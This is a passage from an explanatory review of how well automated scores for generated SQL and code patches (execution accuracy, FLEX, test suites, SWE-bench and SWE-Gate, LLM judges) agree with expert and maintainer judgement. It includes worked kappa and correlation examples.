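The confidence factor can make scores hard to interpret. If the model's confidence that this query is wrong is only 0.6, the score falls to 15, although doubt about an error is hardly evidence of a worse query. A query with the right filters and an uncertain verdict of "correct" scores 50, the same as a query with a missing filter and a confident verdict of "potentially incorrect".

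The evaluation of STEF consists of average scores for three unnamed assistants (87.4, 82.1 and 91.3), their 90th percentiles and coverage, which was between 97% and 99%. If coverage means the share of queries that received a score, STEF can score nearly all queries. The evaluation doesn't show that queries with higher scores are more often correct, because it includes no comparison with execution results and no figures for agreement with people. The confidence thresholds were chosen using developers' judgements of real queries, but the evaluation doesn't include a measure of how closely the two are related.

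The three 90th percentiles, 96.2, 93.5 and 98.1, are also puzzling because the formula can't give any query a score between 90 and 100. They might describe averages over groups of queries, but there is no explanation.

STEF also has the model assume that every table and column in the query exists. A query that filters on an invented column, `annual_pay`, instead of `salary` can score 100 and then fail when someone runs it. A schema check would catch this, but STEF is designed to work without the schema. Another rule treats a `LIMIT` of 1,000 or more as a harmless safety measure unless the user asked for a fixed number of results. If a user asks for all 5,000 customers, a query with `LIMIT 1000` could therefore omit 4,000 of them without lowering its score.

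### An error, a minimum or a plausibility score

The query with `order_date = '2024'` returns no customers, but the query for the first half of the year returns three. If the full-year result should include every customer from the first half, these methods can establish that at least one of the two queries is wrong.

Suppose the model writes ten queries for the original question. Eight contain the bad filter and return nothing, while two return the right four customers. The disagreement is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the error rate must be at least 16%. The actual error rate is 80%. A majority vote would choose the empty list.

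STEF could give the bad query a score of 100, because the question asks for 2024 and the SQL appears to filter for it. Only someone who knows how the column stores dates would see the problem. The score measures how plausible the query looks, not the probability that it is correct. For a query on expired logs, where the other two methods have nothing to run, the score may still help a person decide which queries to read first.

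## How well the scores agree with human judgement

Execution accuracy, structural scores and model judges are substitutes for the judgement of a person who understands the task. Researchers have tested them by asking people whether the same code is correct or whether a programmer would use it. The answers to these two questions can differ, since a programmer may find a function useful despite one wrong character, and a project's maintainers may reject a patch that works.

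### Percentage agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Suppose SQL experts accept 70 of 100 queries, and a score accepts 60 of the same 100, including 55 that the experts accept.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score accepts | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Score rejects | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Execution accuracy and human judgement agree on 55 + 25 = 80 of the 100 queries, or 80%. The score makes 5 false accepts and 15 false rejects, so it underestimates the system's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

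Chance alone would produce much of this agreement. If the score accepted 60 queries at random, it would on average accept 42 of the experts' 70 and reject 12 of their 30, for an agreement of 54%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.57$$

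Some papers multiply kappa by 100 and would report 57.

Kappa depends on how much of the code is correct. Suppose the experts and the score each accept 90 of the 100 queries, but only 80 of these are the same. They agree on 80% of the queries, but they would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is −0.11. The score missed all 10 wrong queries, which is not apparent from the 80% agreement. Because kappa depends on the share of correct code, it is hard to compare between samples where that share differs.

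Rank correlation compares the order of systems instead of individual verdicts. For n systems without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between system i's two ranks, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

If the experts rank five systems A, B, C, D, E and the score ranks them B, A, C, E, D, four systems are one place off and the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A score that is 20 points too low for every system still has a correlation of 1, so a high correlation does not show whether the scores are accurate. Researchers also use rank correlation to compare a graded score, such as BLEU, with people's ratings of individual programs.

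### FLEX and three SQL experts

In *FLEX*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024) had three SQL experts judge 200 queries that two text-to-SQL systems had written for BIRD. Half of the queries returned the same result as the reference and half did not. The experts worked independently, then settled their disagreements. They judged 21 of the 100 matching queries wrong and 17 of the 100 others right. Execution accuracy therefore agreed with them on 81% of the queries, with a kappa of 0.62.

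FLEX is a model judge that starts from the execution result. If the generated query and the reference query return matching results, it checks for a false accept, and if the results differ, it checks for a false reject. In both cases the prompt contains the question, the database layout, BIRD's hint and the two queries, but the criteria differ.

| Results match: is the query wrong anyway? | Results differ: is the query right anyway? |
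|---|---|
| Do the tables and columns fit the question? | Are the extra, missing or reordered columns acceptable? |
| Do the filters fit the question? | Do the values differ only in format, such as 0.83 and 83%? |
| Does the query handle empty values properly? | Does the question have another valid reading? |
| Does it handle ties and repeated rows properly? | Is the reference wrong? |
| Does it misuse a clause such as `DISTINCT` or `GROUP BY`? | |

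The prompt includes the results only when they differ. Showing matching results made the judge worse at spotting wrong logic, and its agreement with the experts on those queries fell from 88% to 82%.

With GPT-4o as the judge, FLEX agreed with the experts on 93.5% of the queries, and kappa rose to 0.87. The 95% confidence interval for agreement is roughly 89% to 96%, compared with 75% to 86% for execution accuracy, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Kim and colleagues compared several prompts and models on the same 200 queries, and the best of several results tends to overestimate the true agreement slightly. Two existing judges did no better than execution accuracy. LLM-SQL-Solver, also with GPT-4o, had a kappa of 0.52, and Prometheus-2, an open model trained as a judge, had a kappa of 0.61.

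FLEX depends heavily on the reference. Removing the question lowered kappa only to 0.80, and removing the written criteria lowered it to 0.74, but removing the reference query and its result lowered it to 0.29, far below the kappa for plain execution accuracy. GPT-4o was apparently better at comparing two queries than at working out what a question required. Stronger models may have narrowed this gap, but FLEX's result gives little reason to use a judge of that generation on new questions that have no reference.

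A higher kappa also doesn't guarantee a better estimate of a system's accuracy. The published figures for FLEX imply 12 false accepts and 1 false reject among the 200 queries.

| Method | Queries accepted out of 200 | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 96 | | |
| Execution accuracy | 100 | 21 | 17 |
| FLEX with GPT-4o | 107 | 12 | 1 |

Execution accuracy made almost three times as many mistakes, but they nearly cancelled out, so its total was closer to the experts'.

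Kim and colleagues mainly used FLEX to rescore 50 systems, whose scores rose by about 2.6 points on average on both Spider and BIRD. They conclude that execution accuracy usually underestimates systems, but part of the rise could come from FLEX accepting incorrect queries. For the two systems whose queries the experts judged, the average BIRD score was 57% under execution accuracy and 62% under FLEX. If the 200 queries the experts judged are representative, they would have given these systems about 52%, with a margin of error of 5 or 6 points.

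Scoring with FLEX instead of execution accuracy raised the average score and changed the rankings. Systems moved by about two places on average, and by up to five on BIRD and eight on Spider. Systems built on general models gained most, while models fine-tuned for SQL hardly changed. On BIRD, for example, SuperSQL rose from 57.4% to 64.1%, but the fine-tuned CodeS-15B rose only from 56.5% to 57.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models have learned to write queries like those in the benchmark, so they have fewer false rejects. On BIRD's hardest questions, FLEX found more false accepts than false rejects, so execution accuracy overstated performance there.

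Judging all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set took less than 20 minutes and cost about $6. Volunteers needed two hours for 200 queries.

### Two blinded experts and Spider's test suites

Test-suite accuracy runs each query on several databases, so it should catch many of the false accepts that FLEX looks for. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu and colleagues checked whether using several databases brings the score closer to expert judgement. They used Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 reworded Spider questions, and 1,028 answers from two SQL models, XiYan-32B and Kwai-32B.

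Two SQL experts saw each question, the database layout and the generated query. They had to run the query, but they did not see the reference or any score. They agreed on whether the answer was right in 97.9% of cases (kappa 0.94). The table compares both scores with the verdicts on which the experts agreed.

| Measure | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Single database: agreement | 79.3% | 80.4% |
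| Single database: kappa | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Test suite: agreement | 76.7% | 73.6% |
| Test suite: kappa | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Share of the suite's accepted answers that experts call wrong | 17.7% | 15.1% |
| Share of the suite's rejected answers that experts call wrong | 36.8% | 36.3% |

The experts judged about 80% of the answers correct, so a score that accepted every answer would have agreed with them as often as scoring on the single database did (almost 80%) and more often than the test suite did. The test suite's results are still somewhat informative, since the answers it rejected were at least twice as likely to be wrong as those it accepted. But the experts considered nearly two thirds of the rejected answers correct.

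Faulty references explain part of this. One question asks for the phone number of a student called Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for "timmothy" and "ward" in lower case, but the database stores the names with capitals, so the query returns nothing and a model that returns the right number is marked wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the 508 references are faulty, with an interval of 12% to 23%, based on a sample checked by two other experts.

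Testing on more databases can't solve this problem, because the score compares the model's output with the same reference on every database. It also can't catch a mistake that the model and the reference share. For example, one reference looks for students who have both a cat and a dog by matching first names, so it treats different students called Linda as the same person. A model that also matches first names will pass on any number of databases.

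The errors made the two models look further apart than the experts judged them to be. Among answers with a clear expert verdict, the experts accepted 80% from each model, while the test suite accepted 88% of XiYan's and 76% of Kwai's. The published agreement figures imply that the single database accepted about 90% and 86%, so the stricter test suite exaggerated the difference more than the single database did. About 9% of the answers had no clear verdict, so there could be a small real difference between the models, but not one of 12 points.

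These kappas are far below the 0.62 that Kim and colleagues found for execution accuracy, partly because the two studies used different mixes of queries. Kim and colleagues' sample was half matches and half mismatches, which makes chance agreement 50%, while in Liu and colleagues' sample it is above 70%. Liu and colleagues also tested stronger systems on easier questions, so the benchmark probably caused a larger share of the failures, as with Emergence AI's mismatches on Spider 2.0-Snow. Their study covers only one family of benchmarks and two models, both derived from Alibaba's Qwen, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

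### High agreement on a narrower question

Agreement can be much higher when people answer an easier question. In *AgentNLQ*, Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues (2026) evaluated a text-to-SQL agent at JPMorganChase with a GPT-4o judge that compares the generated result with the reference result. A colleague agreed with the judge on 104 of 106 answers about finance, and a second colleague agreed on 127 of 129 about European football. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.96 in both cases.

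The two reviewers checked the judge's existing verdicts, which could have influenced them. More importantly, they decided only whether the two results matched, not whether the reference was correct. In another part of BIRD that covers payment cards, Bogdanov and colleagues found references that ignore the benchmark's own definition of total price, the amount multiplied by the price. A judge that compares results accurately would reject a query that follows the definition, and a reviewer with the same instructions would agree. Correcting such references raised the agent's accuracy on those questions from 65.6% to 71.9%.

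A kappa of 0.96 therefore shows that GPT-4o can compare two small tables despite differences in format, but not that 96% or 98% of the judge's verdicts about the queries are right.

### Code that fails its tests but saves effort

There is less evidence on how text and structural scores compare with human judgement. Researchers questioned BLEU before today's code models existed. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a paper on assessing code generation models, cites earlier papers that questioned the score for machine translation and for translating code between programming languages. The published evidence for Xcore includes no ratings by engineers.

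One study suggests that text similarity is more useful for predicting what programmers value than for predicting correctness. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, asked 49 experienced programmers to rate generated code. The programmers generally placed a high value on code that passed its tests, but they also valued failing code if it reduced the effort of finishing the task. A hybrid score that combined test results with similarity to the reference had a 14% stronger correlation with their ratings.

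Similarity to a working solution roughly indicates how much repair the code needs. BLEU ranks a broken HumanEval function above a correct loop, but a programmer who notices the function's one extra character can fix it in seconds, whereas an answer with the wrong approach may be useless.

This argument assumes that someone will read the code and find the mistake. It is convincing when an assistant suggests a few lines to a programmer, which is the setting Dibia and colleagues studied. When an agent runs its own code, or a manager who cannot read SQL uses a query, a nearly correct program may be worse than an obvious failure.

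### Patches that maintainers would merge

Tests can also overestimate how useful code is. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for their projects. It recruited four active maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool).

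The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier. They approved each patch or requested changes without knowing who or what had written it.

Maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had once been good enough to merge. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise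 in their decisions.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which agrees with the studies that found wrong patches among SWE-bench's passes. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, but the reason for many failures changed from failed tests to poor code quality in patches that passed. Judged by test scores alone, this would have looked like a large improvement in solving issues.

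The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The human approval rate is based on 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. An unadjusted approval rate of 34% could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 63% after adjusting for the human rate. The projects' standards may also have changed since they merged the human patches, and maintainers could have recognised some of them.

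METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. With a sample this small, the true share of issues with a valid failing patch could be nearly 19%, and Aggarwal and Hu's work on over-strict tests suggests that false rejects are more common than one in 27. Counting more failing patches as acceptable would narrow the gap.

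The study doesn't compare the abilities of models and people, because the human patches had been reviewed and revised before the projects merged them, while each model had a single attempt and no feedback. METR expects better instructions could fix many of the style problems. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may differ for current systems. There is weak evidence that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that were the best at their release.

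### Turning reviewers' requirements into tests

Because maintainers' time is expensive and their decisions vary, *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts requirements from real code reviews into tests. It starts from a reviewer's comment in one project and uses language models to insert a bug into another project where a similar requirement would make sense. Each of the 303 tasks has one set of tests for the bug and another for the requirement. Each also has an example repair that passes only the bug tests, which shows that the bug can be fixed without meeting the requirement, and one that passes both sets, which shows that the requirement can be met.

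In one task, a data library accepts a data type that it can't export. The repair must make the library raise an error, with the additional requirement that the error message name the type. A user trying to find the column responsible would notice the difference.

Four models produced 644 patches that passed the tests for the bug, but 221 of them (34%) failed the tests for the requirement, even though the instructions had stated it. GPT-5.5 had the lowest failure rate, 29.5%, which rose to 45% when the instructions left out the requirement.

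The 45% is harder to interpret than the 29.5%. A test for an unstated requirement can have the same fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench, since a reasonable programmer might not guess that the message should name the type. But some unstated requirements are fair because existing code makes them clear. For example, a developer who changes a public interface should expect objections if programs written for the old version stop working.

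Some models fixed fewer bugs when they were told the requirement. GPT-5.4-mini fixed the bug in 71.6% of tasks without the requirement and 61.7% with it, although more of its patches both fixed the bug and met the requirement when it was stated. Each task was run only once, so chance could explain some of the difference.

SWE-Gate measures agreement with rules that reviewers applied in the past, not with a reviewer's opinion of the patch. A maintainer might waive a rule or object to something that is hard to test, such as a confusing design. SWE-Gate's failure rate and METR's merge rates therefore measure overlapping but different problems.

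### Disagreement among the human raters

People disagree with each other, which limits how well any score can agree with them. The three experts in *FLEX* had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.79 before their discussion. The two people who audited BIRD's references for *SALUS* reached 0.73, and Liu and colleagues' experts reached 0.94. Agreement about whether a patch is ready to merge seems lower, if maintainers reject a third of the patches their own projects had accepted.

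Kim and colleagues found a kappa of 0.87 between FLEX and the experts' joint verdict, and 0.79 among the experts themselves. The higher figure does not show that FLEX judges SQL better than an expert does, because discussion had removed some individual mistakes from the joint verdict.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three experts each make random, independent mistakes on 10% of queries. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

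$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

The majority of the three is right 97.2% of the time. A judge that also makes mistakes on 10% of queries therefore agrees with the majority with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.972 + 0.1 \times 0.028 \approx 0.88$$

The judge is exactly as good as each expert but seems 6 points better. A fairer test would leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the judge with the others.

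He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this test to existing studies of model judges. In one study, six people had rated 400 commit messages (the notes developers attach to their changes) on how well they explained the reason for a change. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement here. It works for any number of raters and treats small differences between ratings as less serious than large ones. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

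| Messages | Raters with one another | One rater with the median of the others | GPT-4 with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The 200 most disputed | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Against the fairer baseline in the second column, GPT-4 is slightly behind on the full set of messages, and its lead on the disputed ones is too small to rule out chance. It seems to beat people on both sets only when compared with the first column.

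Comparing a judge with human raters only on disputed items can favour the judge. An item counts as disputed because the raters' scores are far apart, so those raters are bound to agree poorly on it, whereas the judge's score plays no part in the selection. He et al. showed this with ratings of code summaries. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo had a large lead over the human raters, but a human rater put in the judge's position had a similar lead.

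Newer models did not consistently agree more closely with the human ratings. On the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had an alpha of 0.17 to 0.19 with the median rating, compared with 0.40 for a human rater left out of the median. The nine students who rated the code had an alpha of only 0.23 with one another, so one student's ratings would be a poor predictor of another's.

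Correctness is more objective than readability, so these figures don't set a ceiling for execution accuracy or FLEX. They are more relevant to METR's question, because code quality was one of the main reasons for rejecting patches. When raters disagree about quality, there may be no single correct verdict, and an evaluator learns more from the individual ratings than from their median.

### The results side by side

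The rows in this table are not directly comparable because the studies used different code, had different shares of correct answers and asked human raters different questions. For example, GPT-4o's 98% in *AgentNLQ* does not show that it is a better judge than FLEX, because GPT-4o only had to compare two results. SWE-Gate is compared with a set of tests based on reviewers' comments.

| Score | Yardstick | Sample | Agreement |
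|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy (Kim and colleagues) | Joint verdict of three SQL experts on correctness | 200 queries for BIRD | 81%, kappa 0.62 |
| FLEX with GPT-4o (Kim and colleagues) | Same | Same | 93.5%, kappa 0.87 |
| FLEX without a reference (Kim and colleagues) | Same | Same | 64%, kappa 0.29 |
| Execution accuracy (Liu and colleagues) | Two blinded SQL experts, where they agree on correctness | About 460 answers from each of two models | 79–80%, kappa 0.20–0.31 |
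| Test-suite accuracy (Liu and colleagues) | Same | Same | 74–77%, kappa 0.15–0.22 |
| GPT-4o comparing results (Bogdanov and colleagues) | One colleague per dataset, on whether the result matches the reference | 235 answers for BIRD | 98%, kappa about 0.96 |
| Tests combined with text similarity (Dibia and colleagues) | Ratings of value | 49 programmers | Correlation 14% stronger |
| SWE-bench Verified's tests (METR) | Four maintainers' decisions to merge | 296 patches for 95 issues | Merge rate 24 points below the test score, or 35 unadjusted |
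| Tests for the bug (He and colleagues, *SWE-Gate*) | Tests for reviewers' requirements | 644 passing patches | 66% also meet the requirement |
| GPT-4 on commit messages (He and colleagues, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*) | Median of six ratings of how well the message explains the change | 400 messages | Alpha 0.75, compared with 0.78 for a person |
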